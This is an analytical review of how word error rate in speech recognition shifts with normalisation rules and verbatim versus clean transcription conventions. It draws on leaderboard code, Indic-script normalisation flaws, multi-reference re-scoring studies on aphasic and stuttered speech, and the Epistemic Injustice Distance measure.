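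Rules for contractions and titles can also create errors, because they ignore context. The code expands "he'd left" to "he would left", which doesn't match "he had left". According to a comment in the code, handling all such verb forms would be harder. "St" always becomes "saint", so "Elm St." becomes "elm saint" and doesn't match "Elm Street".

Numbers are the most complicated case. Srivastav and colleagues illustrate the rule with "0" becoming "zero", but the code converts words to digits. It turns "nineteen ninety nine" into "1999", which removes the three errors a spelled-out year would otherwise cause. It also treats "oh" as a zero, even at the start of "Oh, I see". If a recogniser writes an account number in digits, the code drops any zeros at the front, so "06100052" and "6100052" count as the same. But if the reference spells the number out digit by digit, the code keeps the zero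 and the two forms no longer match.

No rule removes repetitions or false starts. Du and colleagues said they had no reliable way to detect stutters and disfluencies on their own platform. On the leaderboard, rules meant for other things sometimes alter repetitions. When someone says "I want two, two tickets", the number rule turns the repeated word into a single figure, giving "i want 22 tickets". An output that omits the repetition is then scored as having a substitution, where one would expect a deletion.

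The acronym rule joins three single letters in a row into one word but leaves two apart, and it counts the word "I" as a single letter. The reference "I, I, I want two tickets" therefore becomes "iii want 2 tickets". An output that drops both repetitions has one substitution in four words, for a WER of 25%. An output that keeps one repetition is closer to what the speaker said, but it has a substitution and an insertion, for a WER of 50%.

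Such collisions are probably too rare to change a leaderboard average much, but the main rules can change it a great deal. Du and colleagues scored 19 recognisers on GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and YouTube videos, and switched off one part of their scoring program at a time. The next table gives the results for the second version of Whisper's large model, which ranked second with a WER of 9.19% when every part was switched on.

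| Part switched off | Whisper's WER | Whisper's rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.19% | 2 |
| Punctuation removal | 22.43% | 14 |
| Filler removal | 9.91% | 3 |
| British and American spelling | 9.22% | 2 |
| Numbers, dates and similar forms | 10.88% | 4 |
| Equivalent forms such as contractions | 10.57% | 2 |

A scoring rule affects the ranking only if systems differ in how they transcribe what it covers. Switching off filler removal raised the error rates of the ten best systems by similar amounts, between 0.57 and 0.72 points, so they mostly kept their places. Switching off the number rules raised Whisper's error rate by 1.7 points, but a recogniser called k2_gigaspeech went only from 9.71% to 9.72% and climbed from fifth to second. Its developers had trained it on GigaSpeech, as its name suggests, and it apparently already spelled numbers out as the reference transcripts did.

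A user's settings can have the same effect. Microsoft's service had an option to turn off the conversion of spoken numbers into digits, so its score stayed at 9.02% with or without the number rules.

### Vowels that disappear from Indian languages

For languages other than English, Whisper's normaliser has no lists of contractions or spellings. It replaces punctuation, symbols and any character that Unicode classes as a "mark" with spaces. In many Indian scripts, vowels that follow a consonant are marks. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, show that the normaliser therefore deletes these vowels and splits words at those points. The Finnish letter "ä" is kept because the normaliser first combines the "a" and its dots into one character.

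This lowers WER in two ways. Some recognition errors are no longer counted, because words that differ only in their vowel signs become identical. The Hindi words for "is" (*hai*) and "am" (*hūn*), for example, are both reduced to the letter for "h". Splitting words also makes the reference longer. The Hindi sentence for "This is an example" grows from four words to five, so one wrong word gives a WER of 20% instead of 25%.

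Manohar and colleagues measured the effect with a small Whisper model and with versions that other developers had trained further on each language. The table shows by how many points Whisper's normaliser lowered WER.

| Language | Original model | Further trained models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

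Part of each fall in WER is legitimate, since removing punctuation should lower WER in any language. Judging by English and Finnish, this accounts for roughly 3 to 5 points. Malayalam's WER could fall by 152 points because it started at 287.4%, as the original model inserted so many extra words.

A blogger, thennal10, publicised the flaw in 2022, soon after Whisper came out. *Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages* compared Whisper's scores with and without the normaliser. The error rate for Tamil was 23.1% with it and 54.9% without it, the difference between a usable recogniser and a poor one. thennal10 also complained that a Hugging Face event for adapting Whisper to new languages had ranked its entries with the faulty rules.

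Manohar and colleagues offered no replacement and called on native speakers and linguists to help write one. Since then, most fixes have come from people working on Indian languages. Suryan (2025), in *Breaking language barriers*, describes a Hindi version of Whisper with normalisation designed for Indian scripts. According to Josh Talks' *Benchmark Report*, researchers added several accepted spellings by hand to the reference transcripts of the Voice of India benchmark. One reason, according to the accompanying blog post (Josh Talks, 2026), is that Hindi speakers may use the English word "doctor", which people write in either Devanagari or Latin letters. *Indic-Transcribe-core*, the documentation of a recogniser for 25 languages, reports Voice of India scores using a version of WER that accepts such variants. *SN-WER* (2026) proposes another measure for languages written in more than one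 script.

The leaderboard's code still had the flaw in June 2026. Both of its normalisers for other languages strip the vowel signs. This doesn't distort the leaderboard's own multilingual rankings, which cover only European languages, but anyone who reuses the code for Hindi or Tamil will get misleadingly low error rates. One of the two also removes accents by default, so German *schon* ("already") and *schön* ("beautiful") count as the same word.

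### Artificial Analysis rewrites the rules

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI products, also started from Whisper's English rules. Its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* records three rounds of additions, in February, April and May 2026. Many of the added rules treat different written forms as equivalent, such as "7:00pm" and "7pm", "mg/dL" and "milligrams per deciliter", or "gmail.com" and "gmail dot com".

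Other additions make the scoring stricter. Artificial Analysis keeps leading zeros in numbers. It also keeps words that a recogniser puts in brackets and removes only labels such as "[music]", whereas the leaderboard's code deletes both. If a speaker says "twelve million, twelve million", the number rule in the leaderboard's code adds the figures to get 24000000. Artificial Analysis keeps them as two numbers, so a recogniser that drops the repetition is penalised. In its separate test of speaker labelling, the company ignores "uh" but counts "mm-hmm" as a word.

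Some of these choices are debatable. Treating "ninety-nine ninety-nine" as "99.99" is right for a price but may be wrong for a reference number. The company also accepts variant spellings of ambiguous names in its own data, such as "Mateo" and "Matteo". That comes close to text processing written for one benchmark, although it applies the same rules to every system. Each change to the rules also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

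Artificial Analysis also asks models that accept written instructions to transcribe the audio verbatim. It corrected the public reference transcripts it uses, aiming for verbatim text. Stating the convention is fairer than leaving it unstated, but a recogniser that can't take instructions has to use its default style. Part of its disadvantage may therefore come from being unable to receive the instruction rather than from poorer recognition.

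### What developers say about training

Training on a benchmark's own training recordings is normal, and ESB's rules expected it. Gandhi and colleagues list training, validation and test portions for every data set. The seven sources behind the leaderboard's eight English test sets in March 2026 come with about 9,500 hours of training speech. ESB forbade training on the test recordings but let developers tune their systems on the validation recordings. Developers could also build a separate model for each data set, as long as they used the same method for all of them. Although they could no longer write special text rules for parliamentary speech, a model trained on parliamentary transcripts could learn those rules.

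Gandhi and colleagues created one of these training sets for ESB from 90% of Earnings-22, a collection of company earnings calls. Artificial Analysis tests recognisers on six long recordings from the same collection. A developer who used the ESB training set may have trained on some of those recordings, which would be a leak of test data rather than convention matching.

Du and colleagues tested four models that had their final training on LibriSpeech, as the models' names indicate. One of these, based on data2vec, came second on clean audiobooks with an error rate of 1.64% but 13th on TED talks with 7.66%. Microsoft's service came tenth on the audiobooks and second on the talks. Du and colleagues suspect that competition on LibriSpeech had become "an overfitting game". A likelier cause than transcription style is that the models had become specialized in clear, carefully read speech. Transcription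 style probably explains little of the difference, since audiobooks contain few disfluencies and the scoring program had removed most differences of form.

Likhomanenko and colleagues rewrote the Common Voice transcripts to match the style of their other training data. They also chose their settings using each data set's validation recordings, which can favour a benchmark's convention just as choosing checkpoints by WER can.

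Much less is certain about the systems at the top of the leaderboard. In October 2025 NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen led with an average WER of 5.63%, followed by the larger version of IBM's Granite Speech at 5.74%, a gap of about one word in 900. Srivastav and colleagues report each model's type of architecture, speed and number of languages, but not what it trained on, whether its developers rewrote the training transcripts, or how they picked the version to release. The steps they describe for adding a model don't require that information either.

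Developers run the leaderboard's public test sets themselves, so they could easily compare several versions of a model and submit the one with the lowest average WER. This is an inference from the procedure and doesn't show that any developer did so. Hugging Face warned about optimisation for the benchmark but named no developer.

CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper that its developers trained to write verbatim transcripts, ranked 11th in October 2025 with 6.67%, while Whisper's own large model ranked 25th with 7.44%. The verbatim style may have helped on the test sets that keep disfluencies, but the additional training could also have improved recognition. An average over all the test sets can't separate the two effects.

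### The case for a shared normaliser

Hugging Face regards standardisation and openness as essential to meaningful benchmarking, and earlier practice supports this view. When each data set had its own recipe, a system could get a lower WER because of a line of code that nobody else used or could see. A single public program treats every system the same way and lets anyone check the result. Outsiders can also find mistakes in the rules and propose corrections, which Hugging Face says has improved its evaluation.

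The company acknowledges that the same two qualities make a benchmark easier to optimise for. A shared normaliser prevents developers from adding their own scoring rules, but a recogniser can still learn each data set's habits from its training transcripts. *asr_eval* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a recogniser further on a Russian data set, it often adapted to the data set's labelling, which created "an illusion of metric improvement". Experiments that alter the audio have since found signs of the same behaviour in some recognisers.

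## Re-scoring experiments: one output judged against several professional transcripts

In a re-scoring experiment, researchers run a recogniser on a recording once, then compare the output with several transcripts that professionals wrote under different conventions. Because the audio and the output stay fixed, any change in WER must come from the references, either from their conventions or from the transcribers' mistakes. Comparing a recogniser's scores on two benchmarks can't show how much the convention matters, because the recordings differ too.

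In December 2024, McNamara and colleagues scored the same speech recognition output against two professional transcripts of each recording, and in May 2026 Choi and colleagues did so with three. *What Counts as an Error?* applies the same idea to stuttered speech, and *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) applies it to African American English.

### Podcasts and earnings calls with two transcripts each

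McNamara and colleagues used 16 hours of American podcasts and 10 hours of company earnings calls. The podcasts have good sound, while the calls have telephone-quality audio and speakers with many accents. Both already had verbatim transcripts, and the researchers ordered a second, clean set from Rev, their employer.

The scoring program aligns the two transcripts of a recording and merges them into one, with a single path where the transcribers agree and a split where they differ. If the transcripts are "I um I want two tickets" and "I want two tickets", then "um I" becomes optional. The program then looks for the path that needs the fewest edits to match the output. An output that includes both extra words, or neither, is scored as having no errors.

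When the scoring program accepts either form, the share of repetitions that the references keep no longer affects the score, so there is no incentive to guess what a benchmark's transcribers did.

The researchers grouped neighbouring differences between the transcripts instead of making each differing word optional by itself. Making each word optional would have lowered error rates further, but it would also have accepted "I I want two tickets", which neither transcriber wrote. Even with grouping, a recogniser can keep the disfluencies in one sentence and drop them in the next without penalty, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee a consistent style.

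McNamara and colleagues also calculated a stricter figure, GOLD WER, which counts errors only in stretches where both transcribers wrote the same words. The table gives their results for OpenAI's commercial service, Rev's own service in its two modes, and Parakeet-CTC, an open model from NVIDIA.

| Recordings | Recogniser | Verbatim reference | Clean reference | Either accepted | Agreed words only |
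|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | OpenAI | 11.21% | 9.62% | 5.45% | 4.43% |
| Podcasts | Rev, verbatim mode | 8.03% | 12.33% | 5.43% | 4.35% |
| Podcasts | Rev, clean mode | 12.47% | 7.06% | 5.24% | 4.29% |
| Podcasts | Parakeet-CTC | 12.02% | 12.90% | 7.25% | 6.10% |
| Earnings calls | OpenAI | 13.11% | 6.41% | 4.50% | 3.83% |
| Earnings calls | Rev, verbatim mode | 7.74% | 14.57% | 6.35% | 5.86% |
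| Earnings calls | Rev, clean mode | 14.06% | 5.37% | 5.29% | 4.62% |
| Earnings calls | Parakeet-CTC | 14.70% | 12.22% | 9.62% | 8.63% |

On the podcasts, the scores of Rev's two modes differ by more than 4 points against either single reference, but by 0.19 points when the program accepts either form. Almost all of that gap was therefore due to style. On the earnings calls, a gap of about one point remains.

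On the earnings calls, Rev's service has the lowest WER against each single reference when run in the mode that matches it, but OpenAI's has the lowest when either reference's form is accepted. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Rev's service was best at capturing the transcribers' styles and OpenAI's was best at capturing what people said.

They also tried the usual remedy of cleaning both texts with rules. For OpenAI's output on the podcasts, their extended version of Whisper's rules lowered WER against the verbatim reference from 11.21% to 9.23%. Accepting either human transcript lowered it to 5.45%, so the rules gave only about a third of that reduction.

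McNamara and colleagues take this as evidence that most evaluations overstate how many errors recognisers still make. They are probably right, but the fall in measured errors makes the overstatement look larger than it is. Adding a reference can never raise the lowest achievable error count, even if the new reference is bad. If one transcriber misheard a name and the recogniser misheard it the same way, the mistake is scored as correct. The researchers acknowledge this, and suggest that a vote among three or more references could correct human errors instead of hiding them.

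The scoring program also takes shortcuts to save time, so it doesn't always find the best route. For Canary-1B, another NVIDIA model, it reported a WER of 15.69% on the earnings calls with either form accepted, although the same output scored 14.83% against the verbatim reference and 8.26% against the clean one. In theory, accepting either form can't raise the WER. The researchers traced the problem to one file in which the model had invented a large amount of text. Without that file, the WER with either form accepted was 6.71%.

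### Three transcripts of aphasic speech

Choi and colleagues chose speech in which the convention should matter more. They selected 8 hours and 58 minutes from the roughly 389 hours of English in AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and control speakers who don't. The selection covers 59 people, of whom 29 were control speakers, 18 had fluent aphasia and 12 had non-fluent aphasia. People with fluent aphasia can produce whole sentences but often use wrong words or sounds, while people with non-fluent aphasia speak in short sentences and struggle to produce words.

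Rev's human transcribers wrote a verbatim, a clean and a legal transcript of every recording. In an example from an earlier draft by Choi and colleagues, a man recalls ordering a dessert. The verbatim version ends "w- uh chocolate with the with the cream". The legal version keeps the "uh" but drops the cut-off word and the repetition, and the clean version has only "chocolate with the cream". The clean version also changes the man's "what else you want" to "what else do you want".

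The whole utterance has 20 words in the verbatim version, 17 in the legal one and 16 in the clean one. A recogniser that reproduced the verbatim version perfectly would make five insertions and one deletion against the clean reference, for a WER of 37.5%. Against the legal reference it would make three insertions, for a WER of 17.6%.

Choi and colleagues tested seven configurations. Five came from Rev AI, the company's automatic service, which lets customers pick a transcription style. The other two were Whisper's large model and CrisperWhisper, which have no such setting.

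| Configuration | Verbatim reference | Legal reference | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI v2, verbatim mode | 9.81% | 10.46% | 17.38% |
| Rev AI v2, clean mode | 16.18% | 11.46% | 9.04% |
| Rev AI v3, verbatim mode | 10.60% | 11.94% | 17.83% |
| Rev AI v3, clean mode | 16.95% | 12.71% | 9.60% |
| Rev AI v3, legal mode | 16.00% | 10.96% | 14.76% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.85% | 20.48% | 19.19% |
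| CrisperWhisper | 29.67% | 26.20% | 30.65% |

Each Rev configuration does best against the reference in its own style. The same verbatim-mode output from version 2 has a WER 1.8 times as high against the clean reference as against the verbatim one. In clean mode, the WER is higher against the verbatim reference, by almost the same ratio.

CrisperWhisper, the verbatim version of Whisper, is an exception to Choi and colleagues' claim that every system does best on the matching convention. It scores best against the legal reference, by about 3.5 points. It also has a higher WER than ordinary Whisper against all three references, including the verbatim one. Errors this frequent probably have causes other than style, but Choi and colleagues don't break down CrisperWhisper's errors by type, so it isn't clear what those causes are.

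### Where the additional errors come from

For Rev's service they do give a breakdown. The next table shows it for version 2, in errors per 100 reference words.

| Mode | Reference | Insertions | Deletions | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Verbatim | 2.18 | 2.81 | 4.82 |
| Verbatim | Clean | 12.26 | 1.30 | 3.82 |
| Clean | Verbatim | 1.03 | 11.34 | 3.80 |
| Clean | Clean | 3.17 | 2.43 | 3.44 |

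Scoring the verbatim output against a clean reference raises insertions by about 10 points and slightly lowers deletions and substitutions. Scoring the clean output against a verbatim reference raises deletions by about 9 points. Substitutions, the clearest sign of misheard words, stay between 3.4 and 4.8 points throughout.

These figures also imply that the verbatim references have about 12% more words than the clean ones. An output's length equals the reference's length plus insertions minus deletions, so the verbatim output is 99.4% as long as the verbatim reference and 111% as long as the clean one. For every 100 words in the clean reference, the same output has about 17 errors when scored against the clean reference and 11 when scored against the verbatim one.

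Choi and colleagues also estimated the distance between the verbatim and clean references directly, and got between 7% and 11% depending on which recogniser's output they used to align the texts. These estimates are probably too low, since turning a 100-word transcript into a 112-word one takes at least 12 insertions. A flawless recogniser that wrote verbatim text would then have a WER of at least 12% against these clean references, which is worse than the 9.04% that Rev's imperfect clean mode achieved.

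Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, ran a contrasting experiment on a much larger sample from AphasiaBank, with 321 speakers who had aphasia and 216 who didn't. They applied the same cleaning to both the reference and the output of six commercial services, first removing fillers, then word fragments, repeated words and repeated phrases. For speakers with aphasia, removing the fragments and repetitions lowered average WER by between 1 and 6 points, depending on the service. Microsoft's, for example, fell from 28% to 26%. Cleaning both sides removes much of the mismatch between them, whereas Choi and colleagues deliberately left it in place by changing only the reference. But a clinic can't tell from a score based on thoroughly cleaned texts whether the recogniser would have kept a patient's repetitions.

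### Epistemic Injustice Distance

Choi and colleagues wanted to know who bears the cost when an evaluation enforces a single convention. They define a measure called Epistemic Injustice Distance (EID), which compares a recogniser's WER under the enforced convention with its lowest WER under any legitimate one:

$$\text{EID}_g = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_g}\Big[\text{WER}\big(h(x),\,r^{(p^\star)}(x)\big)-\min_{p\in P}\text{WER}\big(h(x),\,r^{(p)}(x)\big)\Big]$$

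Here x is a recording of someone in group g, h(x) is the recogniser's output, and r⁽ᵖ⁾(x) is the reference transcript under convention p. The set of legitimate conventions is P, p* is the one the evaluation uses, and 𝔼 is the average over the group's recordings.

The table works this out for version 2 in verbatim mode, with the clean convention enforced.

| Group | WER, clean reference | Lowest WER | EID |
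|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.76% | 4.03% (verbatim) | 4.73 points |
| Fluent aphasia | 26.06% | 13.92% (legal) | 12.14 points |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 30.44% | 17.53% (verbatim) | 12.91 points |

The difference between the non-fluent and control groups is 8.18 points. Choi and colleagues interpret it as an extra burden that the choice of convention places on people with non-fluent aphasia.

This calculation doesn't quite follow the formula, which uses the best convention for each utterance. Choi and colleagues picked one convention for each group, based on the group's average WER. For example, two utterances might each have a WER of 30% against the clean reference, with one scoring 10% verbatim and 20% legal, and the other 20% verbatim and 10% legal. Choosing a convention for each utterance gives an average WER of 10% and an EID of 20 points. Choosing one convention for both gives 15%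 and an EID of 15 points.

The reported figures are therefore approximate lower bounds on what the formula defines. They are only approximate because the formula counts every utterance equally, while the published group rates appear to give more weight to speakers who said more. The 8.18 points are the difference between two underestimates, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

EID also subtracts percentages instead of comparing them as ratios, and that choice determines which group the clean convention appears to hurt more. The non-fluent group's error rate rises by more percentage points, but the control group's rises more in relative terms, since it more than doubles while the non-fluent group's rises by about three quarters. Percentage points are the better measure for someone who has to correct the transcript, because they correspond to the number of wrong words. A claim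 that the convention distorts one group's results more than another's could reasonably use either measure.

### When the measure falls to zero

For version 3 in clean mode, EID under clean scoring is zero for all three groups because the enforced convention is also the one on which this mode scores best.

That would not reassure someone who needs verbatim text. For speakers with non-fluent aphasia, the same output has a WER of 21.61% against the clean reference and 35.35% against the verbatim one. A speech therapist using it to study a patient's restarts would miss many of them, and EID would not measure the loss. If a clean benchmark led every developer to produce clean text, EID under clean scoring would fall to zero everywhere, even as verbatim transcripts became harder to get.

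Choi and colleagues note that a recogniser that produces no text also has an EID of zero, because its WER is 100% under every convention. EID measures how unfavourable the enforced convention is to a given output, not how good that output is or whether anyone's needs go unmet.

The group figures for version 3 call for some caution. The version 2 results imply that control speakers contributed about half the words. With that weighting, the version 3 group rates in clean mode average about 13% against the clean reference, but the published overall rate is 9.60%. The other version 3 results have the same mismatch, which Choi and colleagues don't explain. It doesn't affect the version 2 calculation above.

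### The argument that one convention is unjust

The name of the measure comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who uses "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as knowers, including harm to their ability to make themselves understood. In one form, hermeneutical injustice, people lack shared concepts for making sense of their own experience. Fricker's main example is sexual harassment before the 1970s, when women had no common term for what was happening to them.

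Choi and colleagues apply this to transcription. They argue that a reference transcript depends on a convention, and that several conventions are legitimate. Evaluators who enforce one and call the result "WER" without naming the convention treat a choice as a fact. When the enforced convention is clean, speech full of restarts produces more apparent errors. Clinicians have a well-developed convention for recording such speech, and evaluators could use it, so Choi and colleagues conclude that the burden is avoidable and unjust.

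The general point about unnamed conventions is convincing. The claim about injustice to people with aphasia is weaker, for several reasons.

WER measures the recogniser's errors, and a poor score doesn't directly harm the speaker. Any harm would be indirect, for instance if hospitals bought systems that ranked well on clean benchmarks and those systems then dropped information about patients. That is plausible, but re-scoring doesn't test it.

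The verbatim convention can also penalize disfluent speakers more than control speakers. When evaluators enforce it on version 2's clean mode, EID is 3.68 points for control speakers and 12.80 for the non-fluent group. That gap of 9.12 points is larger than the 8.18-point gap under clean scoring. Disfluent speech contains more words on which the conventions differ, so a mismatch between output and reference adds more errors. The control group has the higher EID in one case, version 3's legal mode under clean scoring.

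Choi and colleagues also assume that clean references are the norm, citing LibriSpeech and Common Voice. Both consist of read speech, where the conventions rarely conflict. In March 2026, half of the Open ASR Leaderboard's English test sets kept at least some disfluencies.

Perhaps the most important evidence comes from people with aphasia. Mei and colleagues, whose study shares an author with the Choi paper, showed several versions of a transcript to six members of a group at Boston University. All six preferred the cleanest version because they felt it best reflected what they had meant to say. Some who were earlier in their recovery also wanted a less edited version as a record of their progress, and participants commonly asked to be able to choose. Six people are too few to represent everyone with aphasia, but their answers suggest that the verbatim convention serves clinicians more than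 the speakers themselves.

Choi and colleagues partly answer this. They distinguish the text a system should give its users from the references researchers should judge it against, and accept that clean text can be the right output. They also concede that the conventions that institutions recognise often come from researchers who study a community, not from its members.

Recognisers make more errors on speech from people with aphasia than on the control group's speech, whichever transcription convention is used for scoring. In version 2's verbatim mode, the non-fluent group's WER is 21.68 points higher than the control group's under clean scoring and 13.50 points higher under verbatim scoring. The smallest gap for any Rev mode is 10.72 points.

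### Reporting a range instead of one number

Choi and colleagues propose that evaluators report WER-Range, the lowest and highest WER across the legitimate conventions. Version 2's verbatim mode would have a range of 9.81% to 17.38%, a width of 7.57 points. A narrow range means the convention has little effect on the score, but it doesn't mean the recogniser is good. CrisperWhisper has the narrowest range of the seven, at 4.45 points, and the highest error rates.

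The range alone also doesn't show buyers which convention produced each score. Version 2's clean mode ranges from 9.04% to 16.18%, almost the same as the verbatim mode, although the two modes suit customers with opposite needs. Choi and colleagues suggest naming the convention beside each figure: 9.81% verbatim, 10.46% legal and 17.38% clean. This is better because a clinic and a captioning company can each find the number that applies to them.

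Choi and colleagues argue against averaging the three scores because equal weights are themselves a judgement about whose needs matter, and because an average hides large differences. A recogniser with a range of 10% to 14% and another with a range of 5% to 19% can have the same average. Their own results show this problem. Version 2's modes average 12.55% and 12.23%, so a buyer who saw only those figures would think the choice between them hardly mattered.

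Unlike a set of overlapping ranges, an average can rank systems, which is largely what leaderboards are for. A leaderboard could instead publish a separate ranking for each convention, but developers would then presumably compete on whichever ranking attracted the most attention.

Testing on many data sets can't replace re-scoring, even if their conventions vary. Choi and colleagues point out that the speakers and recordings vary too, so nobody can tell which difference affected the score.

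### What additional references would cost

McNamara and colleagues expect cost to limit adoption, since two transcripts of each recording cost about twice as much as one. Choi and colleagues answer that a benchmark's creators pay this once, and everyone who later uses the benchmark benefits. Running the recogniser takes the same amount of compute however many references there are, and calculating a few more error rates adds almost none.

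They also suggest that simple rules could derive the other versions from one careful verbatim transcript. McNamara and colleagues' rules missed longer repetitions and much else, which casts some doubt on this. A rule that deletes fillers also can't add "do" to "what else you want".

A cheaper approach than paying for a second full transcript is to have one annotator mark the alternatives within a single transcript, although this relies on one person to think of every legitimate form. *asr_eval* describes a notation in which curly brackets contain the acceptable options, as in {two|2}, and brackets around a single option make it optional. The ticket request would become "I {um I} want two tickets".

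For organisations with little money, Choi and colleagues recommend first naming the convention beside the score, as in "WER = 15% (non-verbatim)", which is free, and then commissioning several transcripts for 10% to 20% of the data. If the score barely changes from one transcript to another, a single reference is enough. If it changes a lot, they recommend spending first on recordings where the convention is likely to matter, such as clinical speech, dialects, children's speech and speech by second-language learners.

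### One company's transcripts, systems and researchers

The basic finding is secure. Scores against a verbatim and a clean reference differ by about 7 points for all four of Rev's verbatim and clean configurations on AphasiaBank, always in the expected direction, and McNamara and colleagues found similar shifts on podcasts and earnings calls. The comparisons between groups are less certain because they depend on one collection of interviews and on only 12 people with non-fluent aphasia. Choi and colleagues report no margins of error and say that future work should check how robust the results are.

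Rev's transcribers also wrote the references for both studies, its service supplied five of the seven configurations in the AphasiaBank test, and its employees were among the researchers on both papers. Choi did part of the work as an intern there. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably favour Rev's service a little because it was trained on the work of the same pool of transcribers. This could make Rev's modes match Rev's references unusually closely, which would make the penalty for a mismatch look larger than it would with another company's transcripts. It can't explain why the same output scores differently against different transcripts, but it makes Rev's advantage over Whisper hard to interpret.

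A more basic limit is that Rev's modes differ because Rev designed them for different customers. *Reverb* (Bhandari, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company built the same kind of control into its open models. Rev trained a recogniser on 120,000 hours of speech with verbatim transcripts and 80,000 hours with clean ones, and added weights that let users choose any style from fully verbatim to fully clean. Rev recommends verbatim output for editing audio, and found that readers of captions preferred a halfway setting.

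When its setting matched the reference, the research version of this model had a WER of 10.30% against verbatim podcast transcripts and 9.08% against clean ones. A single recogniser can therefore follow either convention if its developers have suitable training data and let users choose. The trade-off that Choi and colleagues measured still applies to each output, which can't be both verbatim and clean.

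Neither re-scoring study shows that a benchmark caused any recogniser to favour one style. Whisper is the more relevant case, because it has no style setting and scored 4.66 points better against the clean AphasiaBank references than against the verbatim ones. That preference could come from its training transcripts, from choices its developers made to suit users, or from pressure to do well on benchmarks. Re-scoring its output can't distinguish between these causes.

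## Ranking comparisons: which system looks best when the reference changes

A new reference, like a new scoring rule, changes the ranking of two recognisers only when its effects on their word error rates (WER) differ by more than the gap between them. Suppose recogniser A leads B by 3 points against a clean reference. If switching to a verbatim reference raises A's WER by 6 points and B's by 1, B then leads by 2.

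Rev's clean and verbatim modes swap ranks like this on AphasiaBank, but Rev designed them to differ. Most buyers compare products from different companies, and those products also differ in how well they recognise words. If that difference were large enough, the product with better recognition would rank higher under any convention.

### Eleven recognisers on stuttered speech

*What Counts as an Error?* compares 11 openly available models on 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter. Each clip has a clean and a verbatim transcript. Before scoring, the researchers removed only punctuation and capitals, so every "um" and repetition counted.

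Some of the models predict each word partly from the text they have already produced. Others, called CTC models after the training method connectionist temporal classification, depend more directly on the sound at each moment.

| Model | Output method | WER, clean reference | Rank | WER, verbatim reference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | Uses preceding text | 13.85% | 1 | 21.95% | 2 |
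| Whisper large-v3 | Uses preceding text | 16.13% | 2 | 25.01% | 3 |
| NVIDIA Conformer-Transducer | Uses preceding text | 23.84% | 3 | 28.30% | 6 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | CTC | 25.60% | 4 | 25.49% | 4 |
| NVIDIA Conformer CTC | CTC | 27.43% | 5 | 17.20% | 1 |
| NVIDIA QuartzNet | CTC | 30.75% | 6 | 28.10% | 5 |
| wav2vec2 Large | CTC | 34.26% | 7 | 34.75% | 8 |
| HuBERT Large | CTC | 39.00% | 8 | 34.73% | 7 |
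| SpeechBrain Streaming | CTC | 47.08% | 9 | 42.81% | 9 |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | Uses preceding text | 72.60% | 10 | 62.13% | 10 |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | CTC and attention | 72.76% | 11 | 66.04% | 11 |

Of the systems on this list, Canary is the best choice for a dictation tool for people who stutter, and Conformer CTC is the best choice for a speech therapist. A therapist who chose Canary because of the clean ranking would get a verbatim WER of 21.95% instead of 17.20%. A dictation developer who chose Conformer CTC because of the verbatim ranking would get a clean WER of 27.43% instead of 13.85%, about twice as many errors. The developer could recover part of that loss with a program that deletes repetitions, but the therapist has no similar fix.

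The researchers overstate the result a little when they describe the rankings as substantially unstable. Of the 55 possible pairs of models, only 7 change order, and 4 of those involve Conformer CTC. Without that model, Canary would come first and Whisper second against either reference. The three SpeechBrain models come last against both. Some of the changes are also too small to matter, since HuBERT and wav2vec2 differ by 0.02 points against the verbatim reference, and the researchers give no margins of error. The change in first place is much larger, and it is the one that would change which system a buyer chooses.

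The researchers left numbers in the models' output unchanged, so Whisper's "20 percent" counts as an error against "twenty percent". This can't explain the reversal, because the penalty applies under both references, but it may make Whisper look less accurate than it is.

A model can rank first and still be too inaccurate to use. One speaker said "i had the th the th th therapy". Conformer CTC, the best model on verbatim text, produced "i had the ta the ta they they a rapi". The clean reference is "i had therapy", but Canary produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." It kept a repetition that the clean reference omits and got "therapy" wrong.

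### How a decoder can smooth speech

The researchers had predicted that models which use preceding text would do better on clean transcripts and CTC models on verbatim ones. A model that uses preceding text is called autoregressive. It assigns a transcript $y$ of the audio $x$ the probability

$$P(y \mid x)=\prod_{u} P(y_u \mid y_1,\dots,y_{u-1},\,x)$$

where $y_u$ is the next piece of text. Each piece depends on the audio and on everything the model has written so far. Take "I, um, I want two tickets". If the model learned from transcripts in which "I" rarely follows "I", it may give the second one a low probability even when the recording is perfectly clear.

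A CTC model divides the audio into short time steps. At each step it picks either a piece of text or a blank, and the probability of a whole sequence of picks $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x)=\prod_{t} P(a_t \mid x)$$

A simple rule then merges identical neighbouring picks and removes the blanks. The formula doesn't take into account text the model has already produced, so writing "I" once doesn't make a second "I" less likely.

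A model that uses preceding text can also turn a disfluency into a wrong word. For "just kind of bur bureaucratic stuff", Conformer CTC wrote "bu" for the fragment and got the rest right. Canary wrote "just kind of your bureaucratic self", apparently because it matched the fragment to a plausible word.

A recogniser's design, as well as the benchmarks used to test it, might lead it to write clean text. NVIDIA may have chosen Canary's design for its accuracy, without considering how any benchmark's references treat repetitions, and the tendency to write clean text may have been a side effect.

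The best evidence for this explanation comes from two NVIDIA models that both process audio with a type of network called a Conformer. The autoregressive one, Conformer-Transducer, is 3.6 points better on clean transcripts, while Conformer CTC is 11.1 points better on verbatim ones. According to the researchers, NVIDIA trained its models mostly on the same collection of speech. If these two learned from the same transcripts, the transcripts can't explain the difference in their styles. The researchers conclude that the training method alone can bias a model towards one kind of transcript.

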